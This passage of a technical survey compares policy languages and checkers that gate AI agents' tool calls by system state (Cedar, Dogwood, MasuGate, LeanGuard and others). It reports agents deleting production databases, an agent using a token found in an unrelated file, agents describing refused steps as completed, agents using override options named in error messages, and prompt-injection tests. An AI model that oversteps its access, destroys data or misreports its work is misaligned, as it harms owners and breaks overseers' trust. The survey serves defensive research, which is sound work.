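Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't require an agent to verify a backup before restoring it. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with rules about an agent's earlier calls. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the conditions on past events, then passes the results to Cedar as part of the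 context.

On AgentCore, the gateway records the events itself. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds. A `request` event means that the gateway authorized a call, and a `response` event means that the tool returned successfully. An `error` event means that the gateway denied the call or the tool failed. This rule permits a restore only if the agent has verified the same backup within the last hour:

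```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"DbTarget___restore_backup",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"DbTarget___verify_backup"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.backupId: context.input.backupId,
        output.intact: true
    }
};
```

The line with `backupId` stops the agent from verifying one backup and restoring another. The tool, not the agent, supplies the value of `intact`. The rule distinguishes verified backups from unchecked ones without splitting Recovering into two states. The owner also needs a rule that permits `verify_backup`. Without one, the gateway would deny the verification and record only an error, so the restore would stay blocked.

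Dogwood's main operators could cover several other needs of the database owner:

| Operator | What it tests | Possible rule for the database |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | A matching event occurred in the time window | Restore only a backup verified in the last hour |
| `since within` | Something has remained true since an event | Restore only if the agent has written nothing since it took a safety copy |
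| `count` | The number of matching events | Attempt at most three restores a day |
| `sum` | The total of a value across events | Delete at most 1,000 records an hour |

The choice of event matters when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ reports an example from AWS with a $5,000 limit on transfers. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished, a rule that adds up `response` events allows all three, because there are no responses yet. A rule that adds up `request` events blocks the third. The cap on deletions would need `request` events for the same reason.

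### Sessions and other limits

A Dogwood rule on AgentCore can use only the history of one session, a series of calls that share an ID. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies this ID, and a new session starts with an empty history. In a new session, a restore that depends on an earlier verification is blocked, which is safe, but a limit on deletions starts again from zero. AWS warns that such limits cannot stop a determined caller who controls the session ID, so the owner should not let the agent choose it.

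The documentation sets several other limits:

- A condition can look back at most 24 hours. If a freeze declared on Friday must still hold on Sunday, the rule can't rely on the event that started it.
- A policy can use at most three temporal operators, and an owner can attach 25 such policies to one policy engine.
- Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the active sessions that depend on the engine's history. If the owner edits a rule during an outage, the agent must start a new session and verify its backup again.
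- On AgentCore, `count` counts events, not people, so it can't ensure that two different engineers approved a restore.

Dogwood also loses part of Cedar's main advantage, formal analysis. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions on past events, so a policy set with such conditions can't be compared formally. An owner could preserve part of the analysis by using these conditions only in `forbid` rules. Those rules can't add permissions, so anything the analyzed Cedar rules deny would stay denied. However, a new session can reset prohibitions based on earlier calls.

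In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) compare Cedar and Dogwood with their own system for agents that run shell commands. In their example, an agent may upload a harmless status report but not a confidential inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, the upload command stays the same but must now be denied. Tether gives every file a sensitivity label and passes it on with each copy, however many the agent makes. Dogwood has no such labels, so its rules have to reconstruct the data's path from recorded calls, which works only for a fixed number of steps.

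Sistla and colleagues therefore rate Dogwood's support for stateful policies as partial and Cedar's as absent. They are comparing rivals with their own system, but AWS's documentation supports both ratings. But Tether's labels would not solve the problem of the database's mode, because Tether updates them from the effects of the agent's commands and doesn't yet model what database operations do, though it can block them.

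### The agent's history and the system's state

A record of the agent's calls does not show what has happened to the system, because the system can change without a call from the agent. A disk can fail, the owner can declare a freeze from another console, and customers can add records.

The `since` rule in the table of operators has this weakness. It permits a restore if the agent has written nothing since it took a safety copy. But customers' writes don't pass through the agent's gateway, so the restore could overwrite an hour of orders that the copy doesn't include. The owner may wrongly read the rule as a guarantee that the copy contains all current data.

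A tool that reports the database's mode can bring some information about the system into the history. Suppose a rule permits a restore if a tool called `get_status` returned "Recovering" within the last hour:

| Time | Event | Latest mode in the session's history | Real mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent calls `get_status` | Recovering | Recovering |
| 14:10 | An engineer repairs the data from another console | Recovering | Normal |
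| 14:20 | The agent proposes a restore | Recovering | Normal |

The rule permits the restore at 14:20, and the restore overwrites the repaired data and ten minutes of new orders. With a five-minute window, the gateway would deny the restore and the agent would have to call `get_status` again. A shorter window reduces the risk of relying on stale state but can't eliminate it.

Zhang and colleagues' system, FAVA, has a similar weakness. It can, for example, require an earlier observation that the tests passed before it permits a commit. But it keeps old observations when it adds new ones, so an observation that the database was in Recovering could remain valid after the database returned to Normal, unless a rule also tested for later changes.

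Conversely, the checker can't determine from the database's Recovering mode whether this agent has verified the backup or has already tried the restore three times. A careful restore rule needs both the system's mode and the agent's history.

### AgentSpec can respond to a change of state

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), from Singapore Management University, is a rule language for AI agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger can be a proposed action, the end of a task or a change in the agent's surroundings. The check is a set of conditions, called predicates, that developers define for their own application. The response can be to stop, ask the user, have a language model reconsider, or carry out another action.

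An owner could use it to stop a schema change when a freeze begins:

```
rule @stop_change_on_freeze
trigger state_change
check
    freeze_declared
    schema_change_running
enforce
    invoke_action(cancel_schema_change)
end
```

Unlike a Cedar rule, which works like a permissive, this rule works like an interlock. But it doesn't specify how to detect a freeze. A developer has to write `freeze_declared` as ordinary program code, and any error in the state condition would be in that code. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) also note that the available predicates and observations limit what such rules can express in general.

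The timing also depends on the application. An automated car constantly observes its surroundings, and one of AgentSpec's triggers for cars is the start of rain. For language-model agents, Wang and colleagues define the state by the observations the agent's actions return. If the agent is waiting for a schema change to finish, AgentSpec might not detect the freeze until the next observation arrives.

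AgentSpec permits any action that no rule stops, the opposite of Cedar's default. If the owner forgot to write rules for a mode, the agent would therefore be unrestricted in that mode.

In tests with simulated cars, AgentSpec's rules prevented every traffic violation. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

### Progent and Conseca

Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against the conditions in a policy. According to Zhou and Zhang, it also requires approval before a policy can expand. Sistla and colleagues class both Progent and AgentSpec as stateless, because both systems evaluate each call separately. An owner could still use Progent for a mode change by having an engineer approve a wider policy during an outage. The mode would then determine which policy is in force, without appearing in the policy's rules.

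Conseca, a research system from Google, writes a new policy for every task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe how it works:

1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. A language model receives the task and trusted context, such as the user's name and a list of folders. It doesn't receive material that an attacker could have written, such as the text of emails.
3. The model writes a policy that says which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, and gives a reason for each restriction.
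4. An ordinary program checks every proposed action against that policy.

For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca let the agent send messages only from the user's account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject. It prohibited deleting emails because the task didn't require it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 12 with Conseca, 14 with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that prohibited all changes. Conseca also stopped the agent from obeying a planted email that told it to forward security reports, except when the user had asked it to carry out tasks from urgent emails. The policy that prohibited only deletion did not stop the agent from obeying the planted email. This early test on invented tasks shows that the idea can work, but it does not show how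 often it would fail in practice.

A developer could include the database's mode in the trusted context. The model could then permit a restore if the task begins in Recovering. But Conseca writes the policy when the user makes the request, so the permission would last until the task ended, even if an engineer had already repaired the database. Conseca therefore suits facts that stay the same during a task better than modes that can change within minutes.

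### Agenra and resources found during a task

An owner doesn't always know in advance which resource an agent will need. During an outage, for instance, somebody first has to find the latest intact backup. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such cases. In its main example, an agent may send a report to Alice once. The policy names a trusted directory lookup rather than her address, and the checker stores the address that the lookup returns. The agent can then send the report only to that address.

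For the database, a similar rule could permit one restore, limited to the backup that a trusted catalog returns. Agenra uses up the permission before the tool runs and does not give it back if the tool fails. This prevents an agent from repeating an action whose outcome is unknown, but it would also prevent the agent from retrying a restore that failed because of a brief network fault.

Permissions that an agent can use up make policy changes harder to judge. Suppose an agent may delete objects A and B once each, and the checker uses the first permission that fits:

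| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion of B; one deletion of A | Allowed | Second deletion denied |
| One deletion of A or B; one deletion of A | Deletion of B denied | Allowed |

Under the second policy, deleting A uses up the only permission that could have covered B, even though the policy looks more generous. It also lets the agent delete A twice. Agenra can check whether a revised policy preserves every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Cedar's comparison can't do this because it works on single requests. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra's check on 51 revisions they had written. It approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. Agenra's proofs assume that the agent makes only one call at a time, so they would not cover simultaneous transfers like those in the AWS example.

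### What each language can refer to

All of these languages can test the current request, but they differ in the other facts their rules can use:

| Language or system | State of the controlled system | Agent's earlier calls | Resources found during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | If the application supplies it | No | If the application supplies them |
| Dogwood on AgentCore | If the application supplies it or a tool reports it | Yes, for up to 24 hours in one session | Through recorded tool results |
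| AgentSpec | Through predicates that developers write | Only if a predicate tracks them | Only if a predicate tracks them |
| Progent | By changing the policy | No | By changing the policy |
| Conseca | As trusted context at the start of the task | No | No |
| Agenra | Through trusted lookups | Yes, including used-up permissions | Yes |

Enforcing the four-mode table requires only Cedar and a reliable source for the mode. A rule that requires a verified backup also needs a record of earlier calls, as in Dogwood or Agenra. To stop a schema change that is already running when a freeze begins, the policy system must respond to the state change itself. AgentSpec can do this if a developer writes the code that detects the freeze.

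## How do an agent and its policy checker know the current mode?

Policy languages can test a system's mode, but a program or a person has to supply the current mode. The agent also needs to know the mode, because it chooses which actions to propose. A checker that knows the correct mode can still block an action if the agent is wrong about the mode, but if both are wrong, nothing may prevent the damage. In each of two incidents in 2026, an agent destroyed production data during routine work, and no checker compared its command with the real state of the database.

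### PocketOS: a staging task that deleted production data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

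The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request with the volume's ID. The volume held the production database and its backups, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation.

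When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether several environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the task, but as with Replit's agent, the model generated it after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. The agent could have learned from Railway's documentation that the deletion was permanent. A Railway employee pointed out that the documentation describes this request as permanent in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion eleven days earlier.

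Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. He blames Railway for offering no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab replies in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered all the data. Its API now waits 48 hours before making a deletion final, as its dashboard already did. This delay limits the harm of a false permit even when nobody knows the mode.

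A checker that took the environment from the agent's task could have made the same mistake as the agent, because the task really was in staging. To avoid it, the checker would have had to look up which environment the volume in the request belonged to.

### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reset the production database of a developer's personal website on July 28, 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article based on the developer's Reddit post, is the fullest report.

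The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma empty a disposable copy of the database, called a shadow database, without asking, and then replay all the project's earlier schema changes in it. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the address of the production database as the shadow database. Prisma then emptied the production database and began rebuilding it from an outdated list of changes. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the list did not include them. The agent noticed and reported the damage within minutes. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

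Antipov writes that the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one, but it may instead have overlooked what Prisma does to a shadow database. Comparing the two addresses would have prevented either mistake, and Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for both. The developer had given the agent unrestricted access, so the database accepted the command. The name `diff` suggests a harmless comparison, and a checker that classified the command as a read would have permitted it in all four modes of the example database, even Frozen.

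A setup mistake led to a similar loss earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reports that because a developer named Grigorev had moved to a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish his real system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the real one.

Prisma has since removed the shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), the company's announcement, explains that every Prisma 8 database also carries a marker with its schema version. A migration runs only if the marker matches the version it was written for. Because the check is in the database itself, a mistaken agent can't skip it by accident. Madden says the marker also catches a wrong connection address, but it doesn't identify the database. If staging and production are on the same version, a migration meant for one would presumably run on the other.

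### How well do agents track a changing state?

Experiments suggest that these mistakes are not unusual. *ComplexMCP* (2026) tested agents in simulated software environments and found that they often assumed an environment was empty or in its default state. Some agents bought products the user already had because they had not checked first. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply as tasks grew longer, and models struggled to keep track of facts that changed over many steps.

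*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested a situation similar to a mode change. An agent had to move files, some of which were locked. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had switched but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from earlier messages. The two small models in the study moved locked files much less often when they reasoned immediately before each action. Giving them an accurate table of the locks did not have the same effect.

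When the models did not reason, their answers about the locks became less reliable after a switch, and one model tended to give the outdated value. The models' answers also depended on different parts of the prompt than their actions did. So an owner who asks an agent which mode the database is in can't assume the agent will act on its answer.

### Showing the state, giving instructions, or enforcing it

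*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared ways of giving an agent such information. The agent received a project plan and a long series of requests. The user asked for steps out of order, canceled one, and sometimes mentioned a finished step without wanting it done again. An episode succeeded only if the agent did every requested step that was due, each exactly once, and nothing else.

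The table shows the share of successful episodes for plans with ten steps. "Reasoning" means that the model reasoned before each reply.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction, such as "already done" | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused wrong steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

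In one episode, the larger model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. The success rate was 70 percent with a checklist the agent kept itself, compared with 55 percent with the accurate one. Stronger models may need less help. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 episodes using only the conversation, when the plan stated that each step should happen only once.

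The gate depended on an accurate record. When the researchers corrupted the record, success fell from 98 percent to 72 percent with about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 41 percent with about 1.9. The gate also depended on a program that matched each request to a step. After another model reworded the requests, this program was wrong in about 2.4 percent of turns, or roughly once per 44-turn episode. Success fell from 100 percent to 78 percent with the gate, and from 92 percent to 58 percent with instructions alone. The checklist results barely changed, because the agent still read the request directly.

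On an airline customer service test, the gate raised the larger model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent. On another test, the agent had to recognize from free text when something was due, and a gate that enforced its own assessment lowered the smaller model's score from 63 to 55 percent. Enforcing a mode is therefore worthwhile when a program can establish the mode from recorded facts, but risky when the program has to interpret text.

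### A correct check can come too early

Even if a checker reads the mode correctly, the mode may change before the action takes effect, so the checker can permit an action that the new mode forbids. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines agents that check something with one tool call and rely on the result in a later one. It proposes three remedies. Developers can reword the prompt to make the agent less likely to plan such a sequence. A monitor can recognize risky pairs of calls, stop the second one and alert the user. Developers can also merge the two tools into one, which leaves no time between the check and its use. Together, the remedies reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 percent in a benchmark of 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review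 of the field.

The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. The agent chooses a button from its view of the page, but the page may change before the agent clicks, so the click could do something other than what the agent intended. The paper reports that this problem was common across ten open-source browser agents.

Several agents working at once create a further difficulty, because each can invalidate the facts behind another's permission. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call the result stale authorization. In their example, a team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts:

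| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Team's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a transfer; the checker reads 9 and approves | | 9 |
| 2 | | Proposes a transfer; the checker reads 9 and approves | 9 |
| 3 | The transfer takes effect | | 10 |
| 4 | | The transfer takes effect | 11 |

Both decisions were correct when the checker made them. An ordinary database would not detect a conflict between the transfers either, because they change different accounts.

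The same thing can happen with modes. Suppose two agents both get permission to restore the example database while it is in Recovering. The first restore succeeds, the database returns to Normal, and customers begin placing orders. The second restore then erases those orders.

### How MasuGate keeps a permission valid

Peng and Wu built a system called MasuGate to prevent this. Their condition is that the outcome must be one that could have arisen with the actions running one at a time, each judged by the state immediately before it. In the notation for the database, every action *a*ᵢ that takes effect must satisfy:

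*P*(μ(*s*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ) = permit

Here *s*ᵢ is the state immediately before *a*ᵢ takes effect, not the state when the agent proposed it. MasuGate handles an action as follows:

1. It determines which facts the policy reads, such as the team's spending.
2. It adds the facts that the action itself reads or changes, which the tool's developer has declared.
3. It locks all of these facts, so that no other action involving them can go ahead.
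4. It evaluates the policy and, if the policy permits the action, carries it out before releasing the lock.

In the example, agent B would have to wait for agent A's transfer. The checker would then read 10 and deny the second transfer.

In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Cedar, which received the spending figure with each request, let through about 81 on average. Cedar evaluated the requests correctly, but it has no control over what happens to the figure afterwards. MasuGate let through exactly 50, as did two simpler methods: a single lock on the whole system and a database transaction with the rule written into its code.

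The simpler methods have other costs. A single lock makes unrelated actions wait for each other, which matters more the longer each action takes. These are the transfers per second with 32 clients and 16 separate sets of facts:

| Method | No added work per transfer | 10 milliseconds of added work |
|---|---|---|
| Single lock | About 102 | 53 |
| Hand-written transaction | 89 | About 93 |
| MasuGate | 89 | 86 |

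The hand-written transaction is about as fast as MasuGate, but changing its rule means changing code that has to be trusted. Five sample policy changes required editing 22 lines of such code, compared with 4 in MasuGate.

Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing process with scripted agents instead of language models. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit let through an average of 71.6 purchases, including 12.6 on outdated grounds. Omnigent, another system for governing agents, let through 107.6 purchases, including 41.4 on outdated grounds. MasuGate let through 70.6, all of them valid.

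### When a person takes time to approve

Waiting for a person's approval leaves a longer gap, during which other agents may use up the budget or change the mode. Peng and Wu tested several ways to handle this. In their test, one transfer waited for approval, another competed for the same budget, and 16 others were unrelated.

| Method | Unrelated transfers | Competing transfer | Approved transfer |
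|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything until approval | All wait | Waits | Goes through |
| Check again after approval | Continue | Goes through first | Denied |
| Hold the relevant facts | Continue | Waits, then denied | Goes through |
| Reserve part of the budget | Continue | Denied at once | Goes through |

Checking again is safe but can waste the approver's time. A reservation works well for things an agent can use up, such as money or stock. A mode can't be divided up like this, so for the database the choice is between holding the mode and checking it again. Holds and reservations also slowed other work under heavy load. With 64 teams, 7.5 percent of unrelated transfers finished during a one-second approval when MasuGate used holds, 12.4 percent when it used reservations, and 18 percent when it checked again.

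MasuGate's guarantee covers only changes that pass through it. An administrator's script that edits the spending figure directly can still make a permission stale, and so can a disk failure, which a lock can't delay. Peng and Wu also leave open how to protect actions on outside services that can't take part in a database transaction.

Locking the mode is also a problem during long actions. If a schema change locks the mode for an hour, the owner can't declare a freeze during that hour. The alternative is to let the mode change at any time and keep checking it while the action runs.

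### An excavator that rechecks while it moves

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, tested continuing checks on a simulated 30-ton excavator that receives its tasks from a language model. The operator can close a dump site at any time, even while the excavator is swinging a full bucket toward it. The system works like this:

1. The operator sets the permitted sites, actions and limits. The language model proposes an action, and a separate program calculates the exact motion.
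2. If both pass the checks, a gateway issues a lease, which is a permission that expires, works only once and applies only to that motion.
3. Just before the motion starts, the gateway checks that the permission is still valid and that the arm has not drifted too far since the approval.
4. During the motion, a monitor repeats the check every 10 milliseconds. It also compares the arm's position with the planned path.
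5. If a check fails, the excavator makes a calculated stop. It needs a new lease to continue.

In a test of the gateway alone, none of 552 attack cases led to an unauthorized motion, and all 120 legitimate commands passed. A version that ran its full checks only at approval, and later checked only that the permission was genuine, unexpired and unused, let through 120 attacks. Another version required the machine to be in exactly the same position as at approval. It stopped every attack but refused 24 legitimate commands because the tool had drifted by 4 millimeters, so a recheck needs to tolerate changes that don't matter.

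The researchers then closed the site at different moments after the motion had started. The table gives the worst results. The last two columns are for stops during the swing, and torque is given as a share of the motor's nominal limit.

| Response to the closure | Soil dumped, closed before dumping | Soil dumped, closed during dumping | Peak swing torque | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because checks ended at the start | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
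| Freeze in place | 0 | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 s |
| Calculated stop | 0 | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 s |

The best response depended on what the excavator was doing when its permission ended. Freezing in place kept the most soil in the bucket once dumping had begun, but during the swing it overloaded the motor, and the machine swung back by 25 degrees. The calculated stop slowed the arm gradually and curled the bucket to hold the load.

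All of these results come from simulation, and the simulated machine paused for a median of 142 milliseconds while the program calculated each stop. A real excavator would keep moving during that time. The monitor can react only to changes that reach it, so if a worker walks into a site that the operator has not closed, the permission remains valid.

### What should the checker do when the mode is unknown?

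Sometimes the checker can't determine the mode because the facts are missing, contradictory or too old, but it may still be able to rule some modes out. Suppose the primary copy of the example database is down and no freeze is in force, but the checker can't determine whether a migration was running. The mode must be Migrating or Recovering. Both permit reading and forbid deletion, so the checker can decide on those actions without more information.

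For actions on which the possible modes disagree, it has four options:

| Response | When it is suitable | Example for the database |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The action can wait, and a mistake would be serious | Delete old records |
| Hold | The mode will probably be known soon | Queue a write for 30 seconds |
| Ask a person | Acting and waiting could both do serious harm | Restore a backup |
| Do something safe instead | A useful action is safe in every possible mode | Save a new copy of the data |

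When the checker denies an action, the agent has to learn that it was refused and why. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the smaller model's replies described 70 of 86 refused steps as completed. This no longer happened when the agent received a notice in the same turn. *ComplexMCP* found that models gave up on a task after a temporary error, so the notice should also state whether retrying makes sense. It should not mention a way around the rule. Madden describes older database tools whose error messages named an override option, which agents then used.

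A held action needs a time limit and a new check when the hold ends. Otherwise, the hold only lengthens the time between the check and the action.

**The checker can ask an engineer to approve the action.** The engineer needs evidence that the checker doesn't have, such as the result of a query on the live database, because the approval adds nothing if both rely on the same broken status page. People also lose track of modes, as pilots do. The request should name the action and the database the checker thinks the agent means, so that the engineer can spot a misunderstanding. After the approval, the checker has to test the facts again.

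An action substituted for an unsafe one must itself be safe. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its data, so deleting the volume removed both. A new copy of the example database should go to separate storage and must not replace an older backup, since the current data may already be damaged.

### Actions already under way

None of these responses specifies what the checker should do about an action that has already started. Denying such an action means stopping it halfway, which may be worse than letting it finish. The excavator had to stop differently with a full bucket in mid-swing than it would have at rest, and the reverser in Copenhagen stayed open because a computer interrupted it before it had finished closing.

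A lost signal also calls for a different response than a confirmed change of mode. If the program that reports the mode fails during a restore, the database is probably still in Recovering, and a half-finished restore may leave it unusable. If the owner declares a freeze, the checker knows that somebody wants the changes to stop. One possible set of rules for the database is:

| Action under way | If the mode becomes unknown | If the owner declares a freeze |
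|---|---|---|
| Schema change that can be undone | Continue for one minute, then undo it | Undo it at once |
| Restore into the live database | Finish, but keep customers out | Ask the owner whether to finish |
| Restore into a separate copy | Finish, but don't switch to the copy | Finish, but don't switch to the copy |
| Deletion in batches | Pause after the current batch | Stop after the current batch |

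The owner has to choose these rules before the action starts, because they affect how the agent should carry it out. For example, if a deletion must be able to stop between batches, the agent has to run it in batches. Restoring into a separate copy takes more storage, but it reduces the dangerous part to a brief switch at the end. The checker can test the mode again just before that switch.

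## How well do state-dependent policies work on AI agents in tests?

A test has to count completed tasks as well as forbidden actions, because a policy that stops every harmful action is of little use if the agent can't finish its work. The test closest to the four-mode database concerns customer service, where an order's status serves as the mode. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a policy checker for it in Lean, the language that Cedar's developers also used for their proofs.

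### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard's permits and forbids work like Cedar's. It also has requirements, which are conditions that must be true in addition to a permit. If *p*, *r* and *f* stand for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a proposed call, the decision is:

allow ⟺ (*p*₁ ∨ … ∨ *p*ₖ) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ … ∧ *r*ₘ) ∧ ¬(*f*₁ ∨ … ∨ *f*ₙ) ∧ no errors

The retail policy uses requirements to make permissions follow the order's status:

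| Order status | Cancel or modify | Return or exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | permit | deny |
| Delivered | deny | permit |

Other requirements still apply in the "permit" cells. For example, the customer must own the order and confirm the change.

LeanGuard's "no errors" condition makes it deny the action when a fact is missing, for example because the program that reports a freeze has crashed. Cedar would instead ignore the rule that tests the missing fact.

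Rules can also refer to earlier events, as in Dogwood. Each check can apply to a single resource, so looking up one order doesn't count as having looked up another.

LeanGuard takes its facts from the backend, the database behind the tools, and not from the agent:

1. The agent proposes an ordinary tool call, which LeanGuard treats as untrusted data.
2. An adapter, a program written for the particular application, takes a snapshot of the backend and extracts the facts that the rules need.
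3. LeanGuard evaluates the rules on these facts and on its own record of earlier calls.
4. If it allows the call, it records the call before the tool runs. An operation that may happen only once therefore stays used up even if its outcome is unknown.

Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. If an attacker plants a note there saying the customer has already agreed, it may mislead the agent but doesn't affect the decision. A real confirmation is valid once, for one exact action and one state of the data.

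Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning, which they defined separately from the program. The proof rules out forbidden actions only if the snapshot matches the real state and every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard. Like Cedar's proofs, it can't correct a wrong measurement or reveal a missing rule. A language model drafted the policies from the benchmark's written instructions, and people corrected them by hand.

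### Customer service with and without the guard

In the benchmark, τ²-bench, simulated customers contact a shop, an airline or a phone company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks under three conditions. In one condition, an agent whose call was denied learned only that the call had not run. In another, it also learned which rule the call had failed and received a hint.

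| | No guard | Guard, bare denial | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes that a judging model flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a call counts as "forbidden" when LeanGuard's own policy denies it. The 33 forbidden calls made without the guard are more informative. They occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes, or 2 percent. Fourteen were wrong for the current state, 17 came before a required earlier step, and three broke an outright prohibition; one call fell into two of these categories. The true number may be higher, since the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented.

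Without a guard, the agents proposed 36 calls that were wrong for the current state. Of these, 22 changed nothing, presumably because the tools themselves rejected many of them. Across the two guarded conditions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, of which 157 (about 9 percent) were wrong for the current state. Thirty-six of those were attempts to return or exchange an order that the customer had not yet received. Another 61 broke a rule on payment requests, which blocks, for example, a request to pay a phone bill that is not overdue. These counts include repeated attempts at the same action.

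With feedback, task success fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent. The drop is small enough to be chance (p = 0.21), but that doesn't rule out that the guard lowers task success. Retail success fell by 7.9 points, while the other two domains improved slightly. When the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter model four times on the official test tasks, its retail success fell from 86.9 to 75.0 percent. Part of the loss may come from two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, one of which allows only one modification per order. These two rules stopped 164 calls, more than all the calls that were wrong for the current state.

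The judging model offers a partly independent check, because it compared the agents' actions with the benchmark's written policy. It flagged fewer episodes with the guard, but it also wrongly flagged 18 roaming activations that were correct because the backend showed the phone line was abroad. Its checks also revealed that another language model, which simulated the screen where customers confirm an action, sometimes recorded confirmations wrongly. In one case, the recorded approval left out the customer's payment limit, so LeanGuard applied its rules correctly but to false information.

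Sankar and colleagues also tested Progent and ToolSafe, which checks individual calls and returns feedback. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.6 percent of episodes with Progent and 1.6 percent with ToolSafe, and neither rate differs significantly from the rate with no guard. Among the forbidden calls that got through, 13 of 41 with Progent and 10 of 28 with ToolSafe were wrong for the current state. The comparison favors LeanGuard because LeanGuard's own policy defines which calls count as violations.

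Feedback helped agents recover from denials. With it, they met the missing requirement and successfully repeated the call for 9.1 percent of denied actions, compared with 5.5 percent without it. Agents still did not recover from most denials, often because the action was impossible or already done. LeanGuard can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. In a replay, it found one for 88 of 252 denials caused by wrong argument values, usually within milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on task success is unknown.

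### A read-only deployment under attack

The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an agent follow harmful instructions. The attack is direct if the instructions are in the request itself and indirect if they are hidden in something the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything:

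| | No guard | Read-only with LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The last row shows the effect of granting no writes. Booking a trip, trading a share and sending an email all change something, so the agent can't complete those tasks, however well the guard recognizes attacks. Of the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved only without the guard, 810 first failed on a write that lacked permission. In another 992, all medical, LeanGuard blocked the agent from registering the patient, which every later step depended on. The phone company's tasks rarely require writes. Agents completed 75 percent of its harmless tasks with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent with it.

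This deployment amounts to keeping a database permanently in Frozen. It tests how much protection a ban on writes provides, but provides little evidence about a policy that permits writes in the right mode. Testing such a policy would require allowing the writes that customers need and counting how many attacks exploit them. The rates also exclude about 14 percent of the guarded episodes, which the benchmark could not score.

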